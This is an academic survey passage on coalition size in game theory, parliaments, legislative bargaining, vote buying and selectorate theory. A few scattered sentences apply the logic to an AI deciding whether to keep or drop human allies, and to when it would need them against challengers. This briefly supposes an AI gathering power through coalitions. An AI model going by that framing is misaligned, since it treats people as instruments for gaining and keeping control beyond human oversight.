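Norman Frohlich, a political scientist at the University of Texas, asked when a coalition larger than the minimum can form. In *The Instability of Minimum Winning Coalitions*, Frohlich (1975) argued that minimum winning coalitions are the only possible ones if and only if the people outside have no reason to form a coalition among themselves. Butterworth's game does not meet this condition, because D and E lose 40 if they stand apart but only 30 if they cooperate.

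Five players start with 20 units each, and a winning coalition takes everything the others have. A coalition of three therefore gains 40 units, while a coalition of four gains only 20. A member expelled from the four loses all 20 of his units, whether or not another player loses with him. To stay, he would have to let the other three gain more than 40 between them, so he would lose more than 20 himself, which is worse than expulsion. He has nothing to offer the other three because they can already take all he has.

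Frohlich considered only games with at least five players, so that two potential losers could bid against each other. In Butterworth's game, if D offers 6 to each winner, E can offer 7 for the same place and lose 16 instead of 20. D can then offer 8 and lose 19. The bidding stops at about 8.3, where the buyer loses 20, the same as staying outside. A, B and C then gain 13.3 each, the same as if outsiders could save nothing. If D and E had both refused to bid, they would have lost only 15 each, so the price of a place depends on whether they trust each other.

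McKelvey and Smith reach the opposite verdict from Frohlich on Butterworth's game because they consider different offers. Frohlich showed that three winners and an outsider could all gain by joining together. McKelvey and Smith showed that some members of the resulting four could then gain by breaking away. Frohlich's answer is the better guide when members can make binding agreements, and a surplus partner can then buy a place in the coalition. That place is insecure if any group can leave at any time.

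Russell Hardin, then at the University of Maryland, reached much the same limit as Frohlich. In *Hollow Victory*, Hardin (1976) argued that Riker's argument guarantees minimum winning coalitions in a symmetric game if and only if every member of a losing coalition ends up with his security level, the payoff he can guarantee himself alone. In the notation for the limits on a coalition's value, this means the winners must always gain the full (n − p)γ. Hardin considered the games that meet this condition a very restricted class.

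One of Hardin's examples shows what happens outside it. Four players win 50 together and divide it as 26, 26, 26 and −28. Without the fourth player, the other three would win more than 50, so by Riker's reasoning they should expel him. But they already receive 78 in total, and Hardin noted that they would be worse off without his payments.

Hardin also doubted that the principle applies to large bodies, where Riker and his co-author Peter Ordeshook had thought it most useful. The theorems are easiest to prove when members are interchangeable. But a hundred senators can form about 10³⁰ different coalitions, and if the senators differ, each coalition may have its own value. Hardin also cited roll calls in the House of Representatives, which he thought overwhelmingly violated the principle.

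### The price of a place

Let S be the members who would still win without a partner i. Expelling him raises the coalition's total payoff by v(S) − v(S ∪ {i}). The others will want to keep him only if he accepts a loss greater than that amount, and he will agree only if he would lose even more if expelled. He can therefore pay to stay when his loss outside the coalition would exceed what the others would gain by expelling him.

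| Game | Gain to the others from expelling him | His loss outside | Can he pay to stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, outsiders save nothing | 20 | 20 | no |
| Butterworth's game | 10 | 15 | yes |
| Seven players, fixed tribute of 10 | 0 | 3.3 | yes |

In a zero-sum game, the gap between the two amounts equals what the people outside the coalition would gain if the surplus partner joined them. E would gain 5 if D joined him, and in the tribute game the two existing losers would save a total of 3.3. A surplus partner who adds nothing to the winners can still have bargaining power if he would be useful to their opponents.

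If he would be useless to them too, the others do best to expel him, as long as the spoils are fixed and they can take over his share. If he would be useful, they may still drop him, or someone else, because nothing holds the parties to the bargain. Butterworth's division assumes that they will keep it. If D handed over his 18 units in advance and the others were still free to expel him, they could keep the money and collect the gain from expulsion as well. To last, his offer has to be something that stops when they drop him, such as yearly tribute or continued work, and that they couldn't seize or replace. Human allies would need the same kind of offer to persuade an AI to keep them.

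## The 1970s to the 2020s: how often real governments and legislative majorities are minimal

Theorists in the 1970s could not settle whether a surplus partner can secure a lasting place in a coalition by making concessions. In parliaments, we can at least count the surplus partners, because every party's number of seats is public.

### Three counts of governments

A government can also fail Riker's test by being too small. According to *Minority Governments in Western Democracies* (1973), 74 of the 207 governments (36 per cent) that took office in twelve democracies after the Second World War had no majority in parliament. This figure overstates how common such governments were, because the study left out Britain, West Germany and three other countries on the grounds that they had had none.

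In the widest recent count, *Preliminary Insights into the Formation of Minimal Winning Coalitions in Western Europe*, Improta (2023) classified 698 cabinets in 20 West European countries by number of parties and share of seats. Minimum winning coalitions made up 28.5 per cent, oversized coalitions 31 per cent, and single-party majorities, which have no partner to drop, 16.5 per cent. In *Dying, surviving death, and reincarnating*, Pedrazzani and Zucchini (2023) studied 511 cabinets in 17 of the same countries and found fewer oversized cabinets and more minority ones.

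| Type of cabinet | 698 cabinets, 20 countries, 1945–2021 | 511 cabinets, 17 countries, 1946–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, no party to spare | 45% | 45% |
| Majority, oversized | 31% | 22% |
| No majority | 24% | 33% |

The counts differ partly because of what they include. Pedrazzani and Zucchini leave out Switzerland, Malta and Cyprus, drop cabinets of non-party experts, and include France only from 1966. In France oversized cabinets are the most common type. They also count a new cabinet whenever the prime minister or the set of governing parties changes, so an oversized cabinet that loses a party and carries on is counted as two cabinets.

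Improta found more oversized than minimum winning coalitions, and he takes this as a sign that parties care about policy as well as office. The difference is about 17 cabinets out of 698, and he did not measure any party's policies.

To judge Riker by such shares, we also need to know how often parties would form minimum winning coalitions by chance. Suppose five parties hold 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 seats, and 51 seats win. They can form 13 winning coalitions, but only five are minimal, meaning that they would lose their majority if any party left. If all 13 were equally likely, 38 per cent of winning coalitions would be minimal. The share among the majority coalitions in Improta's data is 48 per cent, which seems to give Riker modest support, but the right benchmark depends on how each parliament's seats were distributed, and neither count includes that calculation.

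Rates also differ widely between countries. Nearly 80 per cent of Austrian and German cabinets were minimum winning coalitions, while Malta, Spain and Switzerland never had one. Malta is not evidence against Riker, because one party usually wins a majority there and governs alone. Switzerland is harder to reconcile with his principle, because its main parties have for decades divided the seats of a joint government by a standing formula, although some of them could have governed without the others. One possible defence is that a large party left outside could force referendums on the government's laws, so a majority in parliament may not be enough to govern.

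### What a Danish and a Finnish test counted

Both recent counts include a party as a partner only if it has ministers. In Denmark this would miss the support parties that help keep governments in office. A support party stays out of the cabinet but votes for it when its survival is at stake, usually in return for policy concessions. Damgaard found that minority governments had been about as common there as majority ones, and that many of them relied on a support party. He therefore counted the governing parties and their support parties together as one winning coalition.

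He had some trouble identifying the support parties. He used an index of how differently parties voted on government bills, and found that support parties voted almost exactly as the governing parties did. But the main parties also voted much alike in 1950–53 and 1965–66, when he could identify no winning coalition. Parties can evidently agree on most bills without any arrangement to keep a government in office.

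Damgaard also had to decide which coalitions had been possible. He ignored parties that none of the four established parties would take as a partner, such as the Communists. This is a reasonable judgement, but each exclusion removes some smaller coalition that might have counted as evidence against the theory.

More than half of the minority cabinets of the 2010s had a public written agreement with a support party outside the cabinet, according to *It’s time we rescued minority governments from their reputation for instability*, an article on the political science blog The Loop. Some governments also depend on outside parties for their majority. *Gobiernos de la Unión Europea* (2025), a list by the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, includes the Bulgarian and Croatian governments of that year among them.

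Many of the minority cabinets in the table were therefore winning coalitions with a partner outside the cabinet, so they do not contradict Riker. They make the share of oversized coalitions uncertain, though, because some of these governments may have had more outside support than they needed.

Laakso's *Rikerin voittavan koalition suuruuden periaate ja sen soveltaminen Suomen eduskunnan äänestyskäyttäytymiseen* tests the principle on 450 votes in the Finnish parliament from 1964 to 1966, 150 under each of three cabinets. For each vote, Laakso noted which parties were on the winning side and compared the number of votes they had to spare with the number they would have had if every deputy had turned up and followed their party. One line-up would have had 50 votes to spare with full attendance and party-line voting, but it averaged about 36 under one cabinet and about 38 under another. Most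 line-ups showed the same kind of gap, which Laakso took as support for Riker.

The gap is weak evidence, because absences alone would produce it. If 125 deputies face 75, the winners have 24 votes to spare. If a fifth of each side is absent, 100 face 60 and the winners have 19 to spare, although nobody has tried to shrink the majority.

Under the first cabinet, eight line-ups were exceptions in which the winners had a larger margin than the party seats implied. In five of these, the seats gave them two votes or fewer to spare. Laakso explained a similar case under the third cabinet by Riker's information effect, since parties with a thin margin run less risk if they gather more votes. None of the eight line-ups occurred more than four times, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that party leaders worked to fill the benches when a vote was close and made less effort when it was not.

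### When the threshold is higher than it looks

A cabinet that seems oversized may be minimal if it needs more than a simple majority to govern. Suppose a parliament has 200 seats and a third of the deputies, 67, can hold up any law until after the next election. A cabinet with 134 seats has 33 more than a simple majority, but if it lost one deputy it could no longer be sure of passing its laws before the election. Parties may also need an additional partner to control a second chamber. Cabinets like these do not contradict the size principle, because every partner is necessary for what the coalition is trying to do.

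Damgaard checked this explanation for Denmark, which had a second chamber until 1953. Governments needed a majority only in the lower house to stay in office, but both houses had to approve laws, so parties might have gathered extra seats to control both. He rejected the idea because most winning coalitions before 1953 did not have majorities in both houses.

American state legislatures allow a better test, because the share of votes needed to override a governor's veto varies from state to state. In five states, including Alabama and Indiana, a simple majority of the legislature is enough. The others require more, usually three-fifths or two-thirds. Across some 16,000 votes on the final passage of bills in 1999 and 2000, excluding those in which more than 95 per cent voted the same way, the winning side averaged about 79 per cent. If leaders were collecting enough votes to override a veto,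 the winning side should have been larger in the states that require more than a simple majority, but it was one percentage point smaller there.

A small effect appears in closer votes. When the governor's party did not control the legislature, so that a veto was a real danger, winning sides were about one and a half percentage points larger under the higher threshold. On budget bills the difference was about 13 points. That figure is based on only 186 votes, but budgets come closer than most bills to Riker's conditions, because money for one district is not available for another. Leaders seem to aim for the true threshold when dividing money, but the threshold can't explain why the average winning side had 79 per cent.

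These large majorities are consistent with Hardin's verdict on roll calls in the House of Representatives. Sustainable Governance Indicators' *Effective Cross Party Cooperation* reports that the Danish parliament also passes its laws with overwhelming majorities. A recent majority government still passed most of its important laws with far more votes than it needed.

Most bills do not divide fixed spoils. Extra supporters of a road safety law, for example, take nothing from the rest. Damgaard mentions that leaders may also want a large majority because it spreads responsibility for a decision and deters people from questioning it. A leader may also buy extra votes to make it more expensive for an opponent to defeat the bill.

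The size principle therefore fails as a general description of votes on bills. This does not refute the theorem about zero-sum games, because these votes do not meet its conditions. But admirers of Riker's book had thought that legislatures fit those conditions particularly well, so the theorem does not apply to many of the cases where they expected it to be useful.

### Why governing parties keep a partner they could spare

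Cabinets are a fairer test than bills, because the number of ministries is roughly fixed. One explanation for oversized cabinets is that they protect the government against desertion. In a minimum winning cabinet, any party that leaves can try to form a majority with the opposition. In August 2019 the League, one of Italy's two governing parties, moved to bring down the government. Two weeks later its partner, the Five Star Movement, was governing with the Democratic Party instead, and only a third of the ministries were still held by the same party.

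In an oversized cabinet, a surplus party that wants to change sides has to persuade another governing party to join it. Suppose four parties with 20 seats each govern together in a parliament of 100, where 51 seats win. If one leaves, the other three still have a majority, with 60 seats. A second party would have to leave too, but by staying it can claim some of the ministries the first gives up. Pedrazzani and Zucchini compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating although both would gain by cooperating. Clifford Carrubba and Craig Volden had made a similar argument in 2000 and 2004.

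If this protection works, oversized cabinets should be replaced by very different governments less often than minimum winning cabinets are. Pedrazzani and Zucchini estimated that oversized cabinets faced 1.07 times the risk that minimum winning cabinets did, which suggests no protection. The estimate is imprecise, because only 56 governments in their data gave way to a very different one between elections. It may also understate the protection, since leaders who fear desertion have the most reason to recruit a spare partner.

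On this account, leaders still want no more partners than they need, but they need enough for the coalition to survive a desertion. This keeps Riker's reasoning but changes the coalition size he predicted. It also explains why a leader who can spare any single partner might want to keep all of them. But it gives a leader who could win without any partners no reason to keep them.

Another explanation is that parties care about policy. The American political scientist Robert Axelrod argued in 1970 that parties form coalitions with their neighbours on the left-right scale. Suppose three neighbouring parties hold, from left to right, 30, 10 and 25 seats out of 100. The outer two have a majority together, so the middle one is surplus. But its policies lie between theirs, so it makes agreement easier and asks for little that they would refuse. If they value this help more than the ministries it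 takes, they do better by keeping it. Such a coalition contradicts the size principle, because it includes a partner it doesn't need to win.

Crombez (1994), in *Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems*, modelled how the size of a government depends on the largest party's size and policy position. A small largest party that stands away from the centre ends up in an oversized government. As it becomes larger and more central, it forms a minimum winning coalition and finally a minority government. Crombez found support for this pattern in eleven parliamentary democracies. The model is close to Riker's idea in that a strong leading party needs fewer partners, but the party's strength depends partly on its policy position, which Riker left out.

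In presidential systems, oversized coalitions are more common where the party system is divided. PoliSciData, a site that summarises political science research, reports this link from a study of 168 coalitions in 18 Latin American countries since 1979. Where a dozen small parties share the seats, each brings few votes, and the president may not know how many of its deputies will follow their leaders. This could make the link another case of the information effect, but it could equally mean that small parties ask for little in return for joining.

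### What happens to the surplus party

Pedrazzani and Zucchini come closest to testing Riker's prediction that coalitions drop surplus partners. They studied 208 cabinets that were replaced without a new election. In 152 of these cases, more than half of the ministries stayed with the party that had held them. At any given moment, an oversized cabinet was about 2.7 times as likely as a minimum winning one to end in this way, and the risk rose with the number of surplus parties.

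They attribute this to the surplus party's weak position. When two necessary parties quarrel, they can settle by taking ministries from the one they don't need. It can accept the loss or leave, and either way the next cabinet looks much like the last. A surplus party that accepts is giving up ministries to stay in government. Like the fourth player in Butterworth's game, it has bargaining power only to the extent that it would be useful to the opposition. The data fit this. The further the largest opposition party stood from the centre of parliament, the more likely a fallen cabinet was to return almost unchanged, presumably because the governing parties had no other partners to turn to.

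But these figures do not count departures of parties. A cabinet also ends when only the prime minister changes, as in Italy in December 2016, when Paolo Gentiloni succeeded Matteo Renzi and 79 per cent of the ministries stayed with the same party. Minority cabinets, which have no seats to spare, had 2.6 times the risk of minimum winning ones of being followed by a similar cabinet, nearly the same as the 2.7 for surplus cabinets. The minimum winning group evidently includes single parties with a majority, which have no partners to quarrel with. The 2.7 is therefore consistent with cabinets shedding surplus partners but probably exaggerates the effect.

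By the usual definition, any change in the governing parties ends a government, and by this measure oversized governments are shorter-lived than minimum winning ones. In *Termination of parliamentary governments* (2022), Shomer and colleagues objected that some of these governments had only gained or lost a minor party and carried on. They counted a government as ended only after an election, a change of prime minister, or the loss of a party that changed its majority status, for example by ending its majority. The difference in duration then almost disappeared. In *Determinants of government duration* (2026), Shomer and Akirav applied the new definition to statistical models of duration and found that the usual one can distort conclusions about what makes governments last.

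The changes that the new definition ignores are the ones that matter for the size principle. Leaving them out nearly closes the gap, so surplus parties must come and go often enough to make oversized governments look short-lived. This supports the prediction that surplus parties change while the core of the coalition stays in power. It doesn't establish how fast oversized coalitions shrink, because some of the changes may be new parties joining, and neither study reports how long a surplus party typically stays in the coalition.

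These figures also do not show whether a party's partners forced it out or it chose to leave. A party whose votes nobody needs has little influence over policy, and its leaders may decide to go into opposition to improve their prospects before the next election. The remaining parties divide its ministries in either case, but only a forced exit supports Riker's claim that winners will get rid of a partner who wants to stay.

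## 1989 to 2021: why a winner may pay for more partners than it needs

The theorists of the 1970s compared coalitions that had already formed and asked which ones their members would leave. They did not specify who makes the first offer, who may reply, or when the contest ends. From 1989, political scientists and economists built models that specified these rules. In some of these models the winner does best with a minimum winning coalition, and in others it spends less by paying more partners than it needs.

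### The proposer keeps 60 of 100

Baron and Ferejohn (1989), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, modelled a legislature whose members each want money for their own districts. A random draw decides which member proposes how to divide the money, and everyone votes on the proposal at once. If a majority accepts, the game ends. If not, the process repeats with another draw.

Suppose five members have 100 units to divide and delay does not shrink the total. Before the proposer is drawn, all five are in the same position, so each can expect 20 on average. If a proposal is rejected, they return to that position, so a member will accept 20 and refuse anything less. The proposer needs two votes besides his own, so he offers 20 to each of two members, gives the other two nothing, and keeps 60.

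In each round a member has one chance in five of proposing and keeping 60, two chances in five of getting 20 as a partner, and two chances in five of getting nothing. That averages 20, so a partner offered 20 is willing to accept.

With n members, the proposer keeps a share of

1 − (δ/n) × (n − 1)/2

where δ is the fraction of the money's value that remains after each rejected proposal. If a rejection destroys a fifth of the value, a partner will settle for 16 and the proposer keeps 68. In a body of 101 members where delay is free, he keeps about half.

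The coalition has the minimum size that Riker predicted, but its members don't get equal shares. The excluded members can't bid against each other for a place, as D and E could in Butterworth's game, because nobody can promise his vote in advance. An excluded member would rather have 10 than nothing, but once offered 10, he does better to vote no if his vote is decisive, since a new round is worth 20 to him.

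The result also depends on the assumption that players ignore the past, so that a member treats someone who left him out of the last proposal like anyone else. Baranski and Morton (2020) point out in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining* that without this assumption, sufficiently patient players can sustain any division, including 20 each. Experimenters can test the assumption by observing how people treat each other after a proposal fails.

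### What people did with the same game

Baranski and Morton pooled the comparable experiments on this game published up to 2018, which gave them 6,580 proposals. The players, mostly in groups of three or five, divided real money over ten or more games and could not tell whom they had played with in earlier ones.

In 62 per cent of the proposals, the proposer gave at least 5 per cent of the money to exactly as many members as he needed, counting himself. Such proposals became more common as players gained experience. But players also often proposed dividing the money among everybody, and voters rarely rejected those proposals.

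Proposers asked for much less than the theory predicts. In groups of five where delay cost nothing, they kept 40 per cent on average instead of the predicted 60, which is closer to the third each partner would get in an equal three-way split. The theory also predicts that the cost of delay changes the proposer's share, but Baranski and Morton found no significant effect.

Proposers got closer to the prediction when the players could exchange messages first. In groups of three, they kept 61 per cent with messages and 52 per cent without, against a predicted 67. In the messages, proposers played voters off against each other, and voters asked the proposer to leave someone else out. Once people could talk, they competed for places in the coalition much as Butterworth's outsiders could.

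After a rejection, players retaliated. In groups of three, when it was their turn to propose, the other two offered the failed proposer 17 per cent of the money on average and each other 32 per cent. In groups of five, members who had voted against the proposal offered 11 per cent to its author and 17 per cent to the others. This contradicts the assumption that players ignore the past, and it gives a proposer a selfish reason to be generous from the start. An AI that felt no resentment would have the same reason to be generous to people who might resent its offers.

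In 2020 Baranski and Morton judged the theory a poor guide to what proposers demand. In the published version (2021), they called the results "qualitatively in line" with it, because minimum winning coalitions were the most common type and proposers got more than their partners. Both judgements are fair, since the theory predicts the size of the coalition better than it predicts the shares.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether winners drop partners, because the game ends as soon as a majority accepts a division. People could retaliate only because everyone still had a vote in the next round after a proposal failed. A partner whom the winners drop after dividing the money may have no such chance.

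### When amendments make the coalition larger

Baron and Ferejohn also considered a legislature that allows amendments, and Britz and Gersbach (2026) reworked that version in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*. After one member makes a proposal, another member, chosen at random, either endorses it or replaces it with his own. The members vote only on an endorsed proposal, and each replacement adds a round of delay.

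A proposer must therefore give a member a larger share to win his endorsement than to win his vote. A member endorses a proposal only if it gives him as much as he could expect from making his own. If it gives him somewhat less, he would replace it given the chance, but he would still vote for it to avoid starting again.

The proposer doesn't know who will get that chance. In a group of three, he needs only one other vote. But if he satisfies only one of the other two, there is an even chance that the draw picks the member he left out, who will delay the decision by replacing the proposal. Satisfying both avoids the delay but gives the coalition one more member than the vote requires.

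Satisfying extra members becomes less worthwhile as the group grows. Each additional member the proposer satisfies raises the chance of an endorsement by 25 percentage points in a group of five, but by only one point in a group of 101. Britz and Gersbach find coalitions above the minimum only when the group is not too large. In larger groups, a proposer may satisfy a small minority and accept that others will probably replace his proposal. The resulting delay can cause such large losses that, before the first draw, everyone would expect to do better under a rule against amendments. *Legislative Process with Open Rules* also reports large losses from delay in an equilibrium that tends to appear in larger legislatures, and shows that the equilibrium Baron and Ferejohn had suggested does not always exist.

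Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) compared the two rules in an experiment where groups of five divided $25, which lost a fifth of its value with each round of delay. Play moved towards minimum winning coalitions when amendments were not allowed. When they were allowed, such coalitions were less common, players divided the money more equally, and agreement took longer.

The proposer in these games doesn't need the extra partner's vote, but the partner can hold up the proposal by offering an amendment, so the proposer pays him not to. If the partner lost that power, the proposer would have no reason to include him.

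### Buying votes before a rival does

Groseclose and Snyder (1996), in *Buying Supermajorities*, found a reason to pay for surplus votes even when the extra voters have no special powers. One side wants to pass a bill and offers money to the voters it chooses. A rival who wants to stop the bill sees those offers and can then make its own, so it has the last chance to break up the coalition. The voters take whatever suits them best before the vote.

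Suppose there are 101 voters and the bill needs 51 votes to pass. Each voter dislikes it slightly and will vote for it only if paid at least c. The rival will spend up to W to defeat it. Suppose the buyer pays 50 + j voters b each.

- The rival must win back j of these voters, which would leave the buyer with 50.
- A voter who receives b for supporting a bill he dislikes is better off by b − c, so the rival must offer him more than that to change his vote.
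- Winning back j voters therefore costs the rival at least j(b − c). It will not try if this is at least W.
- The smallest payment that deters the rival is b = c + W/j, so the coalition costs (50 + j)(c + W/j) in total.

Let c be 1 and W be 8. With 51 voters, the rival has to win back only one and can spend its whole budget of 8 on that voter. Since the rival could pick any of the 51, the buyer must pay each of them 9, or 459 in all. With 70 voters, the rival has to win back 20 and can spend only 0.4 on each. The buyer then pays each voter 1.4, or 98 in all. The buyer saves 361 by paying 19 more people than it needs.

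Each additional voter costs the buyer at least c but lets it pay all the others less. The total cost is lowest when j is about √(50W/c), which is 20 in this example. Buying all 101 voters would cost about 117.

| Rival's budget W | Cost of 51 voters | Cheapest number of voters | Cost of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 459 | 70 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 76.5 | 55 | 60.5 |
| 0.02 | 52.02 | 51 | 52.02 |

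The cheapest coalition gets smaller as the rival's budget shrinks. In this example, a bare majority is cheapest only if that budget is at most a twenty-fifth of the cost of winning over one voter. This fits Groseclose and Snyder's claim that minimum winning coalitions should be rare. They are less rare in small bodies. With seven voters, four of whom can pass the bill, a bare majority is cheapest whenever the rival's budget is at most two thirds of the cost of winning over one voter.

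But their general condition for minimum coalitions was wrong. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, gave a counterexample and worked out the correct conditions for minimum coalitions and for coalitions that include everyone. Groseclose and Snyder (2000) replied in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*. They accepted the error and repaired their condition by assuming that the winner leaves some members of its coalition unpaid because they support the bill anyway. The repaired condition doesn't cover the example of 101 voters, all of whom need paying, but the cost formula applies there directly. Groseclose and Snyder also argued that one of Banks's results supported their view that minimum coalitions should be rare.

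### What happens to the extra voters when the rival is beaten

Surplus partners insure a winner against a rival who might buy some of its other partners, so they should be worth less once the rival is beaten. This is an inference from the cost formula, and it goes beyond the model, which ends with a single vote.

Suppose the buyer has 70 voters, will need their support again, and can change the payments, but the rival's budget has fallen from 8 to 0.02. Keeping all 70 would now cost about 70, while keeping 51 would cost about 52. The 19 extra voters once saved the buyer 361 but now cost it 18, so it does better to drop them. The 51 who remain also lose, because each now gets 1.02 instead of 1.4.

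On this reading, an oversized coalition that formed against a strong rival is poor evidence that winners keep partners they don't need, because the winner needed the extra partners to make the others harder to buy. The same may be true of oversized cabinets that guard against a desertion.

How soon a winner drops surplus partners depends on how sure it is that the rival will stay beaten. If the rival might recover its 8 units next year, and the 19 would be hard to recruit again, paying 18 to keep them could make sense. A winner should drop them fastest when it expects no challenger, and an AI's need for such allies would also depend on whether it expected one.

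The inference also assumes that none of the extra voters would be useful to a new rival in the way D was useful to E in Butterworth's game.

### A test with seven simulated legislators

*Buying Supermajorities in the Lab* (Fehrler and Schneider, 2019) reports an experiment in which 82 students in Zurich played this game in pairs. One student in each pair, the buyer, wanted to pass a bill, and the other, the rival, wanted to stop it. They bid for the votes of seven computer-simulated legislators, each of which voted for whichever side left it better off. The buyer needed four votes and got 300 points for winning. The experimenters varied how much the legislators disliked the bill and how much the rival would gain by defeating it. The table gives the four situations in which all the legislators were alike and the buyer could profitably win.

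| Each legislator's dislike (c) | Rival's gain from winning (W) | Cheapest coalition in theory | Average coalition when the buyer won | How often the buyer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 7 | 5.8 | 80% |
| 19.5 | 12 | 4 | 5.1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 7 | 6.6 | 66% |
| 19.5 | 60 | 6 | 6.2 | 49% |

Successful buyers usually had more votes than they needed, and more still when the rival stood to gain more. They were not good at finding the cheapest coalition, though, and in theory they should have won every time. In the one case where four votes were cheapest, they averaged more than five. That mistake added little to the price, since by the formula five votes cost 127.5 points and four cost 126.

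The averages for successful buyers also leave out those who gave up. When the legislators strongly disliked the bill and the rival stood to gain 60, roughly a third of buyers offered nothing, although they could have won 300 points by spending about 238. If we include the buyers who gave up, buyers paid fewer legislators in this case than when the rival stood to gain only 12, the opposite of the prediction. When the legislators hardly disliked the bill, the number paid rose with the rival's potential gain, from 5.6 to 6.3, as the theory predicts.

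The economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman objected in 2001 that nothing stops a rival from approaching legislators at the same time as the buyer. Groseclose and Snyder let the rival go last because a group that wants to change the law has to build a majority first, and the defenders of the existing law can then respond. If the majority has to hold over several sessions, its opponents get further chances to break it up.

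Fehrler and Schneider tested the objection with another 80 students, who made their offers at the same time. Successful buyers still had about five or six votes on average, but their coalitions now shrank slightly as the rival's gain rose, instead of growing. They fell from 5.8 to 5.5 votes when the legislators hardly disliked the bill, and from 5.1 to 4.9 when they disliked it strongly.

The laboratory results give only limited support to the idea that extra partners are insurance. Buyers recruited more votes against a stronger rival only when the rival could answer their offers, and then in only one of the two comparisons that include everyone. The surplus in the simultaneous game looks more like Riker's information effect, because buyers could not see the offers they had to beat.

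### Paying people because their votes don't matter

A buyer may do better with extra votes even without a rival. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, consider a committee of three in which two votes pass a proposal. Each member dislikes the proposal by an amount between 0 and 1 that only that member knows. The buyer wants to be certain that the proposal passes.

If the buyer pays two members, each knows that the proposal fails without his vote. A member who dislikes it almost as much as possible will vote yes only for a payment of about 1, so the buyer must pay 2 in total to be certain that it passes.

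If the buyer publicly offers all three members the same amount, a member loses by voting yes only when his vote decides the result, which happens when exactly one of the others votes yes. Suppose each member votes yes if his dislike is below some cutoff v. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is 2v(1 − v), so a member at the cutoff expects to lose 2v²(1 − v) by voting yes. This loss is never more than 8/27, or about 0.30, so if the buyer offers each member more than that, no such cutoff can hold and all three vote yes. The total payment is about 0.89, less than half the cost of paying two members.

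Here a surplus member lowers the price of every vote by making each one less important. The published version, *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (2024), shows that when members vote at the same time, a buyer who wants to be certain of winning pays at least 50 per cent more members than the votes it needs. If it needs 51 votes, it pays at least 77 members.

They assume that the members can coordinate on whatever response suits them best, which makes the buyer's task harder. They also assume that the members believe the buyer will pay. The saving disappears if the offers are secret, because the buyer could then spend less by approaching only two members. The members know this, so each has to assume that his vote may be decisive, and the price goes back to 1.

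Louis-Sidois and Musolff suggest this explains why ruling parties in undemocratic countries win elections by large margins. With a narrow majority, each faction could be decisive and would demand a lot in return for its support. If everyone expects the party to win easily, people accept small benefits for their support. Such a regime would want many supporters at each election even if it had no serious opponent, but it would have no reason to give any of them much.

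## 2003 to 2026: what dictators, juntas and wartime alliances do with allies after winning

Unlike a vote buyer, who needs votes on one day, a dictator needs supporters for as long as he wants to rule, and no court will make him keep his promises to them. Selectorate theory explains what he has to give them. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a colleague of Riker's who co-wrote the memoir of him, developed the theory with three co-authors, and they set it out in full in their 2003 book *The Logic of Political Survival*.

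### Supporters who are needed but easy to replace

The theory starts from the sizes of two groups, S and W. S is the size of the selectorate, which is everyone from whom a ruler could draw supporters. W is the size of the winning coalition, the part of the selectorate whose support he needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a small group of senior officials.

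Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, use a simple example to show why the size of the winning coalition (W) matters. A ruler has $1,000, enough to provide a public good worth $20 to everyone in the country. With ten supporters, he can instead give each of them $100 in private favours, which they prefer. With fifty, he can give each $20, the same as the public good is worth to them. With a hundred, he can give each only $10, so they prefer the public good.

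S determines how easily a supporter can be replaced. In the model, a challenger appears every year and offers to spend the whole budget on a coalition that must include at least one of the ruler's current supporters. But he can't commit to keeping these people. Once in power he will choose the W people he likes best, and nobody knows beforehand who they are. A defector therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place, while the present ruler has already shown whom he prefers.

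If we leave out public goods and the small differences in how much each supporter likes the ruler, the amount m that he must spend each year to keep his coalition is

m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

where R is his budget and δ is what a unit paid next year is worth today. Suppose R is 1,000, δ is 0.9 and the ruler needs ten supporters.

| People he could choose from (S) | A defector's chance of a lasting place | Yearly pay of each supporter | What the ruler keeps |
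|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 18.2 | 818 |
| 100 | 10% | 11.0 | 890 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10.1 | 899 |

With 100 people to choose from, a challenger can offer each of his ten supporters 100 units in the first year, compared with the 11 they get now. They gain nothing by accepting, because 100 units now plus a one-in-ten chance of 11 a year afterwards is worth about 110 today, the same as a permanent 11 a year.

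None of the ruler's ten supporters is surplus in Riker's sense, because he would fall with only nine. He can still pay each of them little, because 90 other people could do the same job. In the model, a successful challenger also needs ten supporters, but on average he keeps only one of the ten who helped him win. The coalition stays the same size while its members change, much as in the African cabinets that McMullen studied. So a partner who isn't surplus can still be in danger if the winner can replace him.

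If the number of supporters the ruler needs falls from 20 to 10, with S still at 100, his yearly spending falls from 122 to 110 units, a saving of only 12. Pay for each of the ten who remain rises from 6.1 to 11, because a challenger who needs fewer people could offer each of them more. Together they gain about 49 units, while the ten he drops lose 61. In this version of the model, most of what the dropped partners lose goes to the other partners, so supporters who feel sure of their own places have more reason than the ruler to want the group to shrink. *Coups* (2025), an extension of selectorate theory, also focuses on members' welfare and identifies coups as likely when the winning coalition is close to the size at which its members do worst, which is small or intermediate.

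Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the ruler always chooses a coalition of exactly W people, because their model requires a challenger to assemble W supporters himself. If W is 10, the challenger has to recruit 10 people whether the ruler has 10 supporters or 19, so the ruler gains nothing by adding more. They conjecture that without this rule the ruler would recruit more than W. If he falls as soon as he has fewer than 10 supporters, a coalition of 10 collapses when one person defects, while a coalition of 15 collapses only when six do. As in Groseclose and Snyder's model of vote buying, the extra supporters make the coalition harder to buy off.

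### The trouble with measuring W

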